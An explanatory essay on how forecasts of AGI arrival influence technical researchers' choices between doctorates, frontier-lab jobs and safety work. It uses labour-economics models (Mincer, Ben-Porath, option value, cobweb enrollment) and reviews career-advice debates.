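# How beliefs about AI timelines shape where technical talent goes

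## AI timelines and the market for technical researchers

AI timelines are a person's beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. They affect career choices because training takes years and its benefits are spread over decades. Suppose a student finishing a master's degree in machine learning in late 2026 has three offers: a doctorate lasting from autumn 2027 to 2032, a job at a company that trains the most capable AI models, and a post at a nonprofit that studies how such models could do serious harm. If the student expects AI to do nearly all research by 2034, they would expect two years of work as a qualified scientist after the doctorate, compared with twenty-eight if they thought this would happen in 2060.

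It is hard to measure whether people actually choose this way, and whether enough of them do to change who works on what. The same student may also be weighing a poor market for junior programmers and a salary several times the doctoral stipend. Either could be reason enough for someone who had never thought about timelines.

### The terms

A timeline is most informative as a set of probabilities by year. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* illustrates this with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus whose median answer was July 2027. The forecasters gave a 50% chance that the event would happen by that month, so a student who reads the median as a due date ignores the 50% chance that it would not happen until later.

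AI timelines are usually forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Surveys and forecasting sites word the event differently, so a forecast date means little without the exact wording. People have short timelines if they think AGI is more likely than not within about ten years. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the phrase only for the arrival of "Exceptional AGI" before the end of this decade. Morris and colleagues defined that level of ability in 2023, and they expected many of the most severe risks to emerge at it. Someone who expects AGI in 2034 therefore has short timelines in the wider sense but not in DeepMind's.

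A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more. AI safety work is research, evaluation or policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and "technical" safety work excludes policy. The student's three offers do not correspond neatly to capabilities and safety work, because frontier labs employ people on both and a doctorate can be about either or neither.

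### Why the line between capabilities and safety is in dispute

Both definitions classify work by its intended purpose, but its effects can be quite different. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers with safety motives did much of the early work on RLHF. Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to give AI systems the goals people intend. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo points out that RLHF made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently.

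*What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, links alignment-motivated research to ChatGPT. Several researchers with alignment motives worked on WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A colleague later described ChatGPT to the author as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. How much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) contributed is disputed. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had learned only from examples of good dialogue. Against this, the post cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred a small model with RLHF to one over a hundred times larger without it.

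*Safety isn't safety without a social model* generalizes from such cases, contending that safety and alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines" because even tools for inspecting a model's internals help developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. Ngo still distinguishes alignment research from capabilities research, but by method rather than effect. He places research on a model's worst behavior, and on the cognition behind behavior, toward the alignment end of a spectrum. Engineering that raises average performance falls toward the capabilities end, with scaling up models as the central example, and RLHF falls somewhere between.

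*Safetywashing* (2024) correlates models' scores on common safety benchmarks with a general capabilities score, which explains around 70% of the variation in chat models' performance across benchmarks. Where the correlation is high, a lab can improve its "safety" result just by training a more capable model. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general capabilities, not that it is a good benchmark.

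Researchers also disagree about what work counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects that some researchers and organizations limit the term to catastrophic risk from future systems, which excludes people who work on the harms of present ones.

Counts of technical talent depend on whether work is classified by its purpose or its effect. An engineer on an RLHF project in 2020 was trying to improve safety but, according to the critics, was in effect advancing capabilities. Ngo adds that most machine learning research is neither safety nor capabilities work, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to generalize far. Ratios that count all of machine learning as capabilities work are therefore very misleading. Purpose is the better guide for studying career choice, because beliefs influence what people try to do, but it is a poor guide to how their work affects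 the pace of AI.

### Will research work last?

AI researchers have a particular reason to ask about timelines in 2026, because the work at risk now includes their own. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. In October, a safety report on one of the company's models, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but humans remained involved. The picture was less clear by the end of November, when DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers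 ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though this measures the volume of code, not discoveries. In August, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several top researchers left to found Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to accelerate and eventually automate machine learning research, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). These developments don't establish when AGI will arrive, but they do mean that a student who asks what a research skill will be worth in 2032 is asking a question the leading labs have not settled themselves.

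### Four routes from belief to choice

If the student comes to think that AGI will probably arrive by the early 2030s, the most direct effect is on how long they can expect to benefit from training. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent ...* states the assumption behind ordinary career advice, which is that after a six-year doctorate the field will still exist, still be hiring, and still be moving slowly enough for expertise to compound. Without that assumption, a long degree looks like a worse investment, while a course of a few months may look no worse than before.

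Short timelines can also make current pay matter more. Someone who doubts that there will be a salary to earn in 2040 has reason to care more about the one on offer in 2027. This applies even to people who need no further training, such as a professor with an offer from a lab. But someone who expects AGI to make everybody rich has less reason to rush to earn money.

Short timelines create urgency for people who want to affect how AI turns out. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want their careers to do good, asked in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) whether those people should shorten their "impact-payoff horizons", the wait between starting on something and having an effect, whatever cause they work on. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a 2026 interview with the organization's cofounder Benjamin Todd, cited some leading researchers' estimate of a 60%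 chance that AI begins automating AI research by the end of 2028, and warned that the time to influence the outcome could be running out fast. The same reasoning can affect the choice of research topic as well as employer. DeepMind's safety plan concentrates on measures that developers can build into current systems and leaves out foundational work that might take many years to produce results. The stated reason was that timelines are uncertain and short ones are plausible enough to prepare for.

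A person who sees a substantial chance of AGI arriving as early as 2029 or as late as 2060 also has reason to prefer a choice that is easy to reverse. Whether a lab job or a doctorate is easier to reverse depends on the person. Anyone can resign from a lab, but a doctoral place turned down at 23 may be hard to get back at 28. A student can also leave a doctorate after a year. Todd's scenarios range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and he argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

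These routes can lead to different jobs, and most of the routes have nothing to do with safety. A short payoff period and a preference for immediate pay both draw people out of universities, but neither affects what they work on at a company. Urgency can lead people to safety work, but only if they also think advanced AI is dangerous. Even then, they may join a lab's capabilities team, since some of the researchers in *What just happened?* argued that good safety research needed stronger models. So even if short timelines were emptying doctoral programs, safety research would not necessarily be gaining those people.

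*How should my timelines influence my career choice?* was written by a master's student in Amsterdam who had moved to roughly a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. The student had planned to do a doctorate on a safety-relevant subject and then take a research post at a safety organization, but was now considering becoming an engineer instead. Although these timelines were not strictly short, they led the student to consider a narrow change, in training and role, that a count of people by field might miss.

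### Other explanations for the same moves

A weak entry-level job market is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from beliefs about timelines, because AI may be behind both. *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a post by a computer science undergraduate who was considering dropping out or switching majors, cites forecasts of AGI within a few years. The student also feared that current AI alone could make the job market "hyper competitive" by graduation in 2028. The post doesn't make clear which worry mattered more, and perhaps the student could not tell either. A weak market can also hide an effect of timelines. When junior jobs are scarce, more people turn to graduate school, so doctoral applications could rise even while short timelines put some applicants off.

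Higher pay attracts people whatever they believe about AGI. *Who aligns the alignment researchers?* surveys the incentives for capabilities and alignment work and suggests that a person with normal levels of altruism might still prefer capabilities work. The argument doesn't depend on timelines, so if it is right, a researcher who expects AGI in 2070 would take a capabilities lab's offer as readily as one who expects it in 2030.

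Access to computing power may also draw researchers to companies. In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, a former doctoral student recalls regularly thinking of experiments but not running them for lack of computing power. This is one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is right, the pull toward companies should be strongest among people who experiment on large models and weak among theorists, who need little hardware. Beliefs about timelines alone would not lead us to expect that difference.

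Colleagues also influence career choices. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* reports that people in the AI safety community were often surprised to meet someone doing one. A newcomer may drop the idea of a doctorate simply because nobody nearby has one. This influence is hard to separate from that of timelines, because colleagues pass on forecasts as well as habits. Someone who joins an office where everybody expects AGI by 2030 may adopt both the date and the career plan within a month, and will probably cite the date when asked about the plan. Career advisers have a similar influence. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus toward AGI, it also said it would do little to no investigation of careers in other fields, so its readers will find less new material on the alternatives.

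### What would show that a belief caused a move

Much of the available data measures the stock of people in a field, which is the number in it at one moment. The flow is the number who enter or leave over a period. Most people in the stock chose their field years ago, under older beliefs about AI timelines, so a change in those beliefs will appear in the flow first.

The number of people in a field can also mislead about where talent is going. Suppose 1,000 people work in safety and 10,000 in capabilities. Over a year, 300 people enter safety, 6,000 enter capabilities, and nobody leaves either field. Safety has grown by 30%, but its share of the combined workforce has fallen from 9.1% to 7.5% because fewer than one entrant in twenty chose it.

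Even good data on where researchers go doesn't show whether their beliefs about timelines caused them to go there. The effect of short timelines on a student's choice is the difference between what the student chose while believing in them and what the same student would have chosen believing in long ones, given the same job market and offers. Nobody observes both choices, so researchers have to compare groups, which also differ in other ways. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics and engineers with the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about. This view may have led them into safety work, they may have adopted it on the job, or safety organizations may hire people who already hold it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

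Better studies would record people's beliefs about AI timelines before they make a career choice, then track what they do. Much of the existing research records only what people say they will do, but a student who says in an October survey that a doctorate no longer makes sense may still enroll in one the next September.

Researchers can better test whether timelines affect career choices by giving randomly chosen people information that changes their timelines. But such information rarely changes only one belief. A student who reads a convincing case for AGI by 2030 will probably also expect fewer junior jobs in 2028, and may choose differently for that reason alone. Researchers therefore have to ask about near-term jobs and pay as well as AGI, and check whether choices change among people who changed only their expected date for AGI.

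Outside experiments, the best evidence that beliefs about timelines influence career moves comes from moves that run against other explanations. Dean's departure from Google is weak evidence, since a founder's stake in a new company could explain it as well as any belief about automated research. An engineer who leaves a frontier lab for a safety nonprofit at a fraction of the salary is stronger evidence, because neither higher pay nor access to computing power can explain the move, although the influence of friends still might.

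## What labor economics predicts when a skill may soon lose its value

Economists treat a degree as an investment. A student gives up pay for some years in return for higher pay afterward. For careers that last decades, Mincer (1974) derived a formula in *Individual Acquisition of Earning Power* for how much higher the later pay must be to make up for the lost pay. Adding one term extends the formula to students who think AI may cut their careers short.

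### The break-even pay ratio

Suppose a student can take a job today that pays w₀ a year, or train unpaid for T years for a job that pays w₁ a year. Both salaries stay constant and continue indefinitely. The student discounts future pay at a rate r, because money in hand can earn interest. At 5% a year, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth e^(−0.25), or 78 cents, today.

If AI threatens both jobs, the hazard rate h is the chance per year that it ends the value of both, given that it has not done so yet. The chance that the jobs still exist after t years is e^(−ht), so a dollar of pay due in t years is worth e^(−rt) × e^(−ht), or e^(−(r+h)t), today, which is the same as if the interest rate had risen from r to r + h.

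Adding up the pay over all future years gives w₀/(r+h) for the job open now. Pay from the other job starts T years later, so its total comes to w₁e^(−(r+h)T)/(r+h). Training pays only if this second total is larger, which means

w₁/w₀ > e^((r+h)T)

When h is zero, this is Mincer's formula. Forecasts usually give a median date rather than a hazard, but h can be calculated from the median. If the median is M years away, the jobs have an even chance of lasting that long, so e^(−hM) = 1/2 and h = ln 2/M, or roughly 0.69/M.

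A stipend lowers the required ratio because the student gives up only the difference between the salary and the stipend. If the stipend is a fraction s of w₀, the ratio falls to s + (1 − s)e^((r+h)T). The table applies both formulas to a five-year doctorate, with a discount rate of 5% and a stipend of 40% of w₀.

| Median date when both jobs lose their value | Hazard per year | Chance of this before graduation | Required w₁/w₀, unpaid | Required w₁/w₀, with stipend |
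|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| 21 years away | 3.3% | 15% | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| 14 years away | 5.0% | 22% | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| 7 years away | 9.9% | 39% | 2.11 | 1.66 |

A student with a stipend who expects AI never to take over their job, with or without a doctorate, needs the degree to raise their pay by 17% to break even. If their median estimate for when AI will take over is seven years away, they need a 66% raise. For an unpaid six-month course, the same change in beliefs increases the required raise only from 3% to 8%.

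Mincer's simple formula assumes that people who study for longer also retire later, so career length doesn't affect the result. But AGI would arrive on the same date however long someone had studied, so longer study would leave less time to use the skill. Mincer also worked out the case of a fixed retirement age, in which the ratio of trained to untrained pay needed to justify the training rises as the working life gets shorter. He thought the choice of assumption made little difference, because a year's pay lost four or five decades from now has little value today.

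How sure a student is of the date makes a large difference when the date is near. A student who was certain that AGI would end both jobs in exactly seven years would need a ratio of about 4.0, because two years of salary must make up for five years without one. With a constant hazard and the same median, the ratio is 2.11, because the student still has a one-in-four chance of a career that lasts beyond 2040, and long careers provide much of the degree's expected value. For a date 21 years away, certainty and a constant hazard give almost the same ratio (1.52 and 1.51). So two students who both quote a median of 2033 can reasonably make opposite choices if one is much surer of the date.

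### Training for a job that will last longer

The prediction can reverse if the two jobs face different hazards. Let h₀ be the hazard for the job open now and h₁ the hazard for the job after training. Training then pays if

w₁/w₀ > ((r + h₁)/(r + h₀)) × e^((r+h₁)T)

Suppose the student's median estimate is that junior programming will keep its value for seven years and the occupation that requires training will keep its value for 21. The required ratio is then 0.84, so the student should train even if that occupation pays 16% less. If the median were 21 years for both jobs, the one that requires training would have to pay 51% more.

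Shorter timelines can therefore make training more attractive, but only up to a point. Suppose the median time until the trained job disappears is always three times that of the other job. The required ratio is about 1.00 when the medians are 63 and 21 years, and falls to 0.84 when they are 21 and 7. It rises to 1.54 when they are 3 years and 1 year, because even the safer job will probably be gone before the student qualifies.

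The formula overstates the gain from training early because it assumes that people whose first job disappears never earn anything again. A programmer who could retrain as a nurse in 2033 has less reason to do it in 2027. Whether expecting AI soon is a reason to study less depends on which jobs the student expects it to take first.

### Why a pay gap matters more when time is short

Short timelines also magnify the effect of differences in pay. If a company raises the salary the student could earn today by $10,000, the salary they would need after an unpaid five-year doctorate rises by $12,800, assuming no hazard of the skill losing its value. It rises by $21,100 if the median time to that loss is seven years.

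They also favor high pay now over pay that grows slowly. A salary that grows at a rate g is worth its starting level divided by (r + h − g). With growth of 2% a year, someone who expects no obsolescence should accept a starting salary up to 40% below a flat one, because growth eventually makes up the difference. If their median date for obsolescence is 21 years away, the acceptable cut shrinks to 24%, and at seven years it shrinks to 13%. A university post that starts at 70% of a company's flat salary and grows 2% a year would therefore be the better deal only for the person who expects no obsolescence.

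This makes it hard to separate the effect of pay on a move from the effect of beliefs. A professor who gets a large offer and shortens their timelines in the same year may leave because of both, when neither alone would have been enough, and then no fixed share of the move is due to pay.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts pay after AGI as zero and doesn't account for living standards afterward. If AGI made everybody rich, the pay lost during a doctorate would matter less. But if AGI ended wages while the owners of shares and land grew rich, savings made beforehand could be worth far more than usual, and the student would have more reason to take the high salary than the formula implies. Economic theory can't show which of these outcomes to expect.

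The model also leaves out the enjoyment of study. Suppose a doctoral student receives a stipend of 40% of the salary and values a year of research as much as the missing 60%. Then s is effectively 1, the required ratio is 1 at every hazard, and timelines no longer affect the decision. Economists call the pay people give up for such features of a job a compensating differential. Someone choosing a career for its effect on the world also weighs something other than w₁.

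Most people's forecasts do not have a constant hazard. A student may put the chance of AGI at 2% next year and 15% in 2032. A constant hazard with the same median would overstate the risk during the years of study and understate it in the years just after.

### Learning over a working life

The reason for adding h to r goes back to Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*. Human capital means skills and knowledge that raise a person's future output or pay and that cost time or money to acquire. In Ben-Porath's model, a person divides each year between earning and learning, and the stock of skill wears away at a constant rate δ. With N years of work left, a skill that adds one dollar to yearly earnings is worth

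(1 − e^(−(r+δ)N))/(r + δ)

The interest rate and the rate at which a skill deteriorates enter Ben-Porath's model only as a sum, and he notes that they have exactly the same effect. Deterioration reduces a skill's value gradually, while a hazard is the risk of losing all of it at once. This difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about average earnings, but someone who fears ending up with nothing would mind the hazard more.

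Each extra unit of skill costs more the faster a person tries to learn. People therefore learn until the cost of one more unit equals its value, and they learn less as their remaining working years shrink. They begin with full-time study and no earnings, then combine work with steadily less learning, and invest nothing in skills on their last day of work. Most training goes to the young because they have the longest time to use it.

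Losing ten years of use reduces a skill's value more when fewer years remain. At a discount rate of 5% and with no depreciation, a skill worth $1 a year has a present value of $17.30 with forty years left and $15.50 with thirty, aloss of about a tenth. Going from seventeen years to seven cuts it from $11.50 to $5.90, a loss of almost half. Ben-Porath assumed that people could borrow freely and knew when their working life would end, and he left out leisure and uncertainty. Those assumptions are reasonable in a thought experiment but less realistic for a 23-year-old who has to pay rent.

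Employers also influence how much people learn. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can let AI do a task or keep a less skilled worker engaged in it. Keeping the worker engaged lowers output today and means paying that worker more later, but it preserves a skill the firm will need when the AI fails. As AI fails less often, the firm does less to maintain the skill. The same AI progress that makes a doctorate look risky may therefore also reduce how much a graduate who skips it can learn on the job.

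### The value of waiting

So far we have assumed that the student must choose once and for all. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard account of irreversible investments that can be delayed. The chance to wait for news has a value, called option value. Investing gives up that value, so the expected return has to cover it as well as the ordinary cost.

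Suppose the doctorate costs $100,000 in lost pay and brings gains worth $260,000 today if AGI is decades away, but nothing if AGI comes soon. At even odds, starting now is worth $30,000 on average. If waiting a year would reveal when AGI is coming, the student could enroll only if it is decades away. Waiting would then be worth about $76,000 on average after discounting for the delay, so it is the better choice even though enrolling now would be profitable on average.

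The result depends on the student's chance of getting the place again later. Enrolling now is better if that chance is below about 39%. The result also depends on the cost of dropping out. If quitting after a year limits the loss to $20,000, enrolling now is worth $70,000, nearly as much as waiting with a guaranteed place. The student can then reverse the decision to enroll at a fairly low cost, which keeps both possibilities open.

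Waiting for news about AGI makes sense only if waiting provides new information. If the hazard rate, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, is known and constant, a year without AGI provides none. At the end of 2027, the median arrival date would be as many years away as it was at the start. Waiting has option value when the hazard rate is uncertain, for instance because it is unclear whether AI will soon automate AI research. A person who is confident in short timelines therefore has less reason to stay flexible.

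### Do students look ahead?

All of this assumes that students form a view of the job market years in advance. The main argument over whether they do concerns American engineers. Richard Freeman's 1976 paper, *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers*, covered their job market from 1948 to 1972. In a cobweb model, students respond to salaries when they enroll but graduate four or five years later. High pay attracts a large class, which pushes pay down when it graduates. The lower pay then discourages the next class, and the cycle repeats.

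Whether the swings die out depends on how strongly pay responds to class size and how strongly enrollment responds to pay. Suppose a class 10% too large cuts starting pay enough to make the next class 6% too small. The class after that is 3.6% too large, and the swings keep shrinking. Freeman (1982), in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply*, called the engineering cycles "stable and dampened". As a rough rule, a 10% rise in a profession's pay would bring in fewer than 10% more entrants at first, but 30% to 40% more after some years if the higher pay lasted. The workforce as a whole responds much less, because few older specialists retrain.

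*Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (Syverson, 1988) replicated Freeman's model and extended it to 1986. It found that research and development spending and the relative starting pay of engineers were important predictors of first-year enrollment, but demographic trends were not.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, agreed that enrollment is very sensitive to career prospects but disputed that students look only at present conditions. In an earlier version of their model, described in the National Academies workshop report *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, pay depends on the number of engineers and the demand for them, and the number of new students depends on the lifetime earnings they expect. Ryoo and Rosen tried versions in which students judged by current, past or future pay, or a mixture, and concluded that students look ahead.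 For example, fewer freshmen enter when engineering schools are already full, as we would expect if they foresee a crowded market at graduation.

Enrollment data don't firmly settle whether workers are forward-looking when they choose occupations. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that a cobweb model of occupational choice fits the data almost as well as a model with fully forward-looking workers, even though large changes in demand were forecastable. The two models differ strikingly in simulations of what happens next.

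A student who judges by current salaries will ignore a forecast of AGI by 2033 until pay or hiring falls. Only a forward-looking student responds to the forecast itself. Most of the large responses on record were to conditions students could already see. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* reports that American universities produced four times as many petroleum engineering graduates in 2013 as in 2003, after retirements and a jump in oil prices had raised hiring and starting pay. It is unclear whether the recent falls in computer science enrollment are a reaction to forecasts or to the current job market.

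Demand is harder to foresee at the doctoral level. According to the National Academies report, the delays are longer and turning points in demand appear in the data only years later. Research grants also create demand for doctoral students as laboratory staff, whether or not anyone will want to hire them afterward. A university could fill more doctoral places in 2027 just because it had won more grants.

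Enrollment is an imperfect measure of both student interest and the supply of engineers. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (2023) estimated that undergraduate degrees rise by about 1.3% for each 1% rise in employers' demand, but the response depends on colleges' capacity as well as on what students want. Immigration can also fill a gap within about a year, according to another National Academies report, so fewer domestic students need not mean fewer engineers.

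### How fast technical skills have lost value

Technical skills were losing value well before AGI became a common concern. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) compared the skills listed in online job advertisements in 2007 and 2019. They classed a skill as obsolete if at least 1,000 advertisements mentioned it in 2007 and it had vanished or become a fifth as common by 2019. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that became obsolete, such as Adobe Flash. By 2019, 47% of advertisements for these jobs required at least one new skill, compared with 29% across all occupations.

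Deming and Noray explain the effect on careers as a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker leaves school with skill H, learns an amount a each year, and loses ground because a share Δ of the job's tasks is new each year. Pay in year t is proportional to (H + (t − 1)a)(1 − Δ)^(t−1). If H = 10 and a = 1, pay doubles after ten years when the tasks never change, rises by 63% when 2% of tasks are new each year, and rises by only 20% when 5% are.

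Earnings data for college graduates fit this pattern. Computer science and engineering majors earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers but 33% more at 50. The share working in computing and engineering fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at 50, almost entirely because of moves into management outside technical fields. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, an earlier version of their 2020 paper, Deming and Noray estimated that the return to applied technical degrees fell by more than half within ten years. In the 2020 version, a drop that steep appears for people in technical jobs who had majored in something else, whose pay advantage fell from nearly 40% to 20% in a decade.

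These rates are small next to the hazards implied by short timelines. Even if all of those 16% of advertisements were for jobs whose skills had lost all value, the loss would be about 1.4% a year, compared with the 9.9% a year implied by a median forecast of seven years. That 1.4% is still an overstatement, because the average advertisement lists nine skills and may lose only one. Programmers also adapt. Deming and Noray cite a study of Apple's decision to stop supporting Flash, which found that demand for the skill disappeared quickly but programmers' wages did not suffer, because they soon learned other skills.

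Fast change can even raise the value of new training. When computers were transforming technical work in the 1980s, young technical workers gained in pay relative to older ones because new graduates had the new skills. Their advantage rose from near zero in the mid-1970s to 24% in the mid-1980s, then fell to 8% in the mid-1990s as change slowed. So a student who expects AI to keep replacing one set of tools with another has reason to train, preferably briefly and in the newest skills. Only a student who expects AI to replace programmers too has reason to doubt all training. For students between these two views, general education offers some insurance, and Deming and Noray cite earlier models in which workers invest in it as a precaution.

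Their data also give a reason to be careful about inferring why people leave technical work, since able people were leaving it early for reasons unrelated to AGI. Graduates who scored well above average on an aptitude test were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average scorers to work in technical jobs at 23, but only 1.6 points more likely at 34.

### Schools that teach what AI is about to replace

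The skills students learn also depend on what schools offer. *Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) models a school that divides students' time between two skills. The central assumption is that AI makes one of these skills, such as routine coding, both easier to teach and less well paid.

Suppose an hour of lessons in either skill used to be worth $10. AI tutoring lets students learn 50% more coding per hour, so an hour of coding lessons would be worth $15 at the old salaries. If AI also cuts the pay for coding by 60%, the hour is worth $6. Peterson's "naive" planner values the hour at $15 and teaches more coding, while an "informed" planner values it at $6 and teaches less. The model's main proposition is that the gap between the two planners keeps widening as AI spreads.

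The naive planner teaches too much of a skill A, such as coding, whenever pay for it falls while pay for the other skill does not. The widening gap depends on the stronger assumption that, for the informed planner, the loss in pay outweighs the gain in teaching. If AI tutoring improved faster than coding salaries fell, the informed planner would also teach more coding, though still less than the naive one.

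Peterson's evidence for the central assumption is a pilot survey of 20 educators, who rated how much AI would help teach particular skills. Peterson compared their ratings of 90 skills with an index, built with a language model, of how easily AI could replace each skill at work. The rank correlation was 0.377 on a scale from −1 to 1, a moderate link between two sets of opinions. Peterson calls the evidence suggestive. The study did not measure what students learned or what employers paid them.

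In a cobweb model, students fail to foresee how many others will enroll. Peterson's planner makes a different mistake, failing to connect AI's effects in the classroom with its effects on pay. A school could therefore keep expanding its programming courses while its best-informed students were trying to leave the field.

### Predictions the data could refute

If short timelines discourage training because they leave less time to benefit from it, they should discourage long programs far more than short ones, and unfunded programs more than funded ones. If applications fell equally for six-month courses and five-year doctorates, that would count against this explanation and look more like a loss of interest in the field.

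Comparing workers by age is another way to test whether beliefs about AI timelines affect training. A 25-year-old has decades of earnings at stake if AGI arrives in 2040 instead of 2060, but a 58-year-old who plans to retire in 2035 has none. Shorter timelines should therefore reduce young workers' interest in training, bringing it closer to that of their older colleagues. If workers near retirement cut back on training just as sharply, the cause is probably something else, such as less support from employers.

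The effect should also depend on the original forecast. For an unpaid doctorate, moving the median from 2060 to 2050 raises the required pay ratio only from 1.42 to 1.48, while moving it from 2043 to 2033 raises it from 1.57 to 2.11. People who make the first revision should mostly keep their plans. If a survey found that they abandoned doctorates as often as people who made the second, the result would be hard to reconcile with the model.

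Forward-looking students should switch fields before salaries and hiring fall, while students in a cobweb model, who respond to current job market conditions, should switch only afterward. If enrollment changes only after the job market does, forecasts of AGI probably have little effect on what students choose to study.

Where people go when they leave may be the most revealing. Someone who expects AI to take over programming but not medicine has good reason to switch to medical school. That reason disappears if they expect AGI to end nearly all paid work by 2034, since a doctor who starts training in 2027 might barely qualify by then. A large move from computer science into medicine would therefore be evidence that students fear for programming jobs and are not planning for AGI.

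## How people reason from short timelines to a career, and what those who acted report

The break-even formula for pay also works for people who choose a job for its effect on the world, if w₁ stands for a year's impact instead of salary. Someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has to act before the dangerous system exists, much as someone who works for pay has to earn it before AI takes the job. But impact depends more than pay does on what other people do, because a safety researcher may add little if a thousand others already work on the same problem. Impact can also be negative, since a job at the wrong company might bring the catastrophe closer. So people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about what to do.

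### Is a doctorate too slow?

The argument against long training is that safety work helps only if researchers finish it before AGI arrives, and a doctorate takes five or six years. If AGI comes in about that time, the new graduate will have nothing useful left to do and should have skipped the degree.

An adviser at 80,000 Hours answered this argument in early 2023, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI was July 2027, before a six-year degree started then would end, but forecasters also gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. They gave a 9% chance that something had already met the question's criteria. Excluding that 9%, a career that started six years late would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if the doctorate made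 the person a little more than twice as effective.

The hurdle depends on whose forecast the student uses. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses several. Ord's own forecast is for "transformative" AI, which could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and would double the pace of scientific progress. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. On that forecast, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value and needs to be only 1.25 times as good as the alternative. Ord also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose forecast implies a 63% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before the next US presidential term ends in January 2033. A student who graduated then would keep 37% of a career's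 value, so that career would need to be 2.7 times as good as the alternative. The hurdle only about doubles between a fairly long forecast and one of the shortest, and part of that increase comes from the longer wait.

The 80,000 Hours adviser thinks that a person's fit with a particular doctorate, including the supervisor and the research group, can easily matter more than a factor of two. Ord remarks that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that, after allowing for timelines, a project that takes five to ten years to pay off would still be the best choice about half the time. The argument depends heavily on these guesses, which come from experienced people.

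The 45% figure is also probably too low. It multiplies a career's value by the chance that AGI has not arrived by graduation, a shortcut that is exact only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, when it hasn't already, stays constant. The Metaculus forecast has a long tail, so anyone still working in 2029 could expect many more years before AGI.

Another simplification is to treat the degree as pure delay, which the adviser calls "badly wrong". Doctoral students do research, and the adviser cites as examples alignment researcher Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of a doctorate. People who skip the degree also spend their first years learning, and some careers are closed to them.

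The most substantial objection was that the adviser's post understated the reasons for urgency. A commenter estimated that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. Work that helps build the community would then lose 10–20% of its value with each year's delay, and a year of such work now might be worth three to ten times as much as a year of it a decade later. Over ten years, steady growth of 10% gives a factor of 2.6 and 20% gives 6.2, so the top of that range requires faster growth early on. The commenter added that some research has to happen in sequence, so ten people working for ten years will achieve far more than a hundred people working for one.

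The adviser accepted the point but doubted that the effect was large. A doctorate mostly replaces a person's most junior years, which are the least productive. Researchers who work shortly before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. If the field grows by adding beginners, experienced people who can direct them may become more valuable.

The two nearly agreed by the end. The commenter conceded that moving a median from 25 years away to 20 should make little difference, but thought the choice could be quite sensitive to the probability of AGI within ten years. That seems right, and it limits the claim in the post's title. A student can mostly ignore a rise in that probability from 10% to 15%, but not a rise to 60%.

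The adviser also pointed out that the most advanced models are harder to study at a university, a less obvious drawback of a doctorate. This matters because, if AGI does come soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods. A student with short timelines therefore has reason to hesitate over where a doctorate happens as well as how long it takes. The adviser suggested first checking whether the job one wants requires a doctorate at all.

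### Planning for the scenario in which one person matters most

Some people entering AI safety instead estimate the chance that AGI arrives around each of three dates: 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, they write down the plan they would follow if they were sure of it and how much that plan would reduce the risk. Then they multiply each plan's effect by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the largest product.

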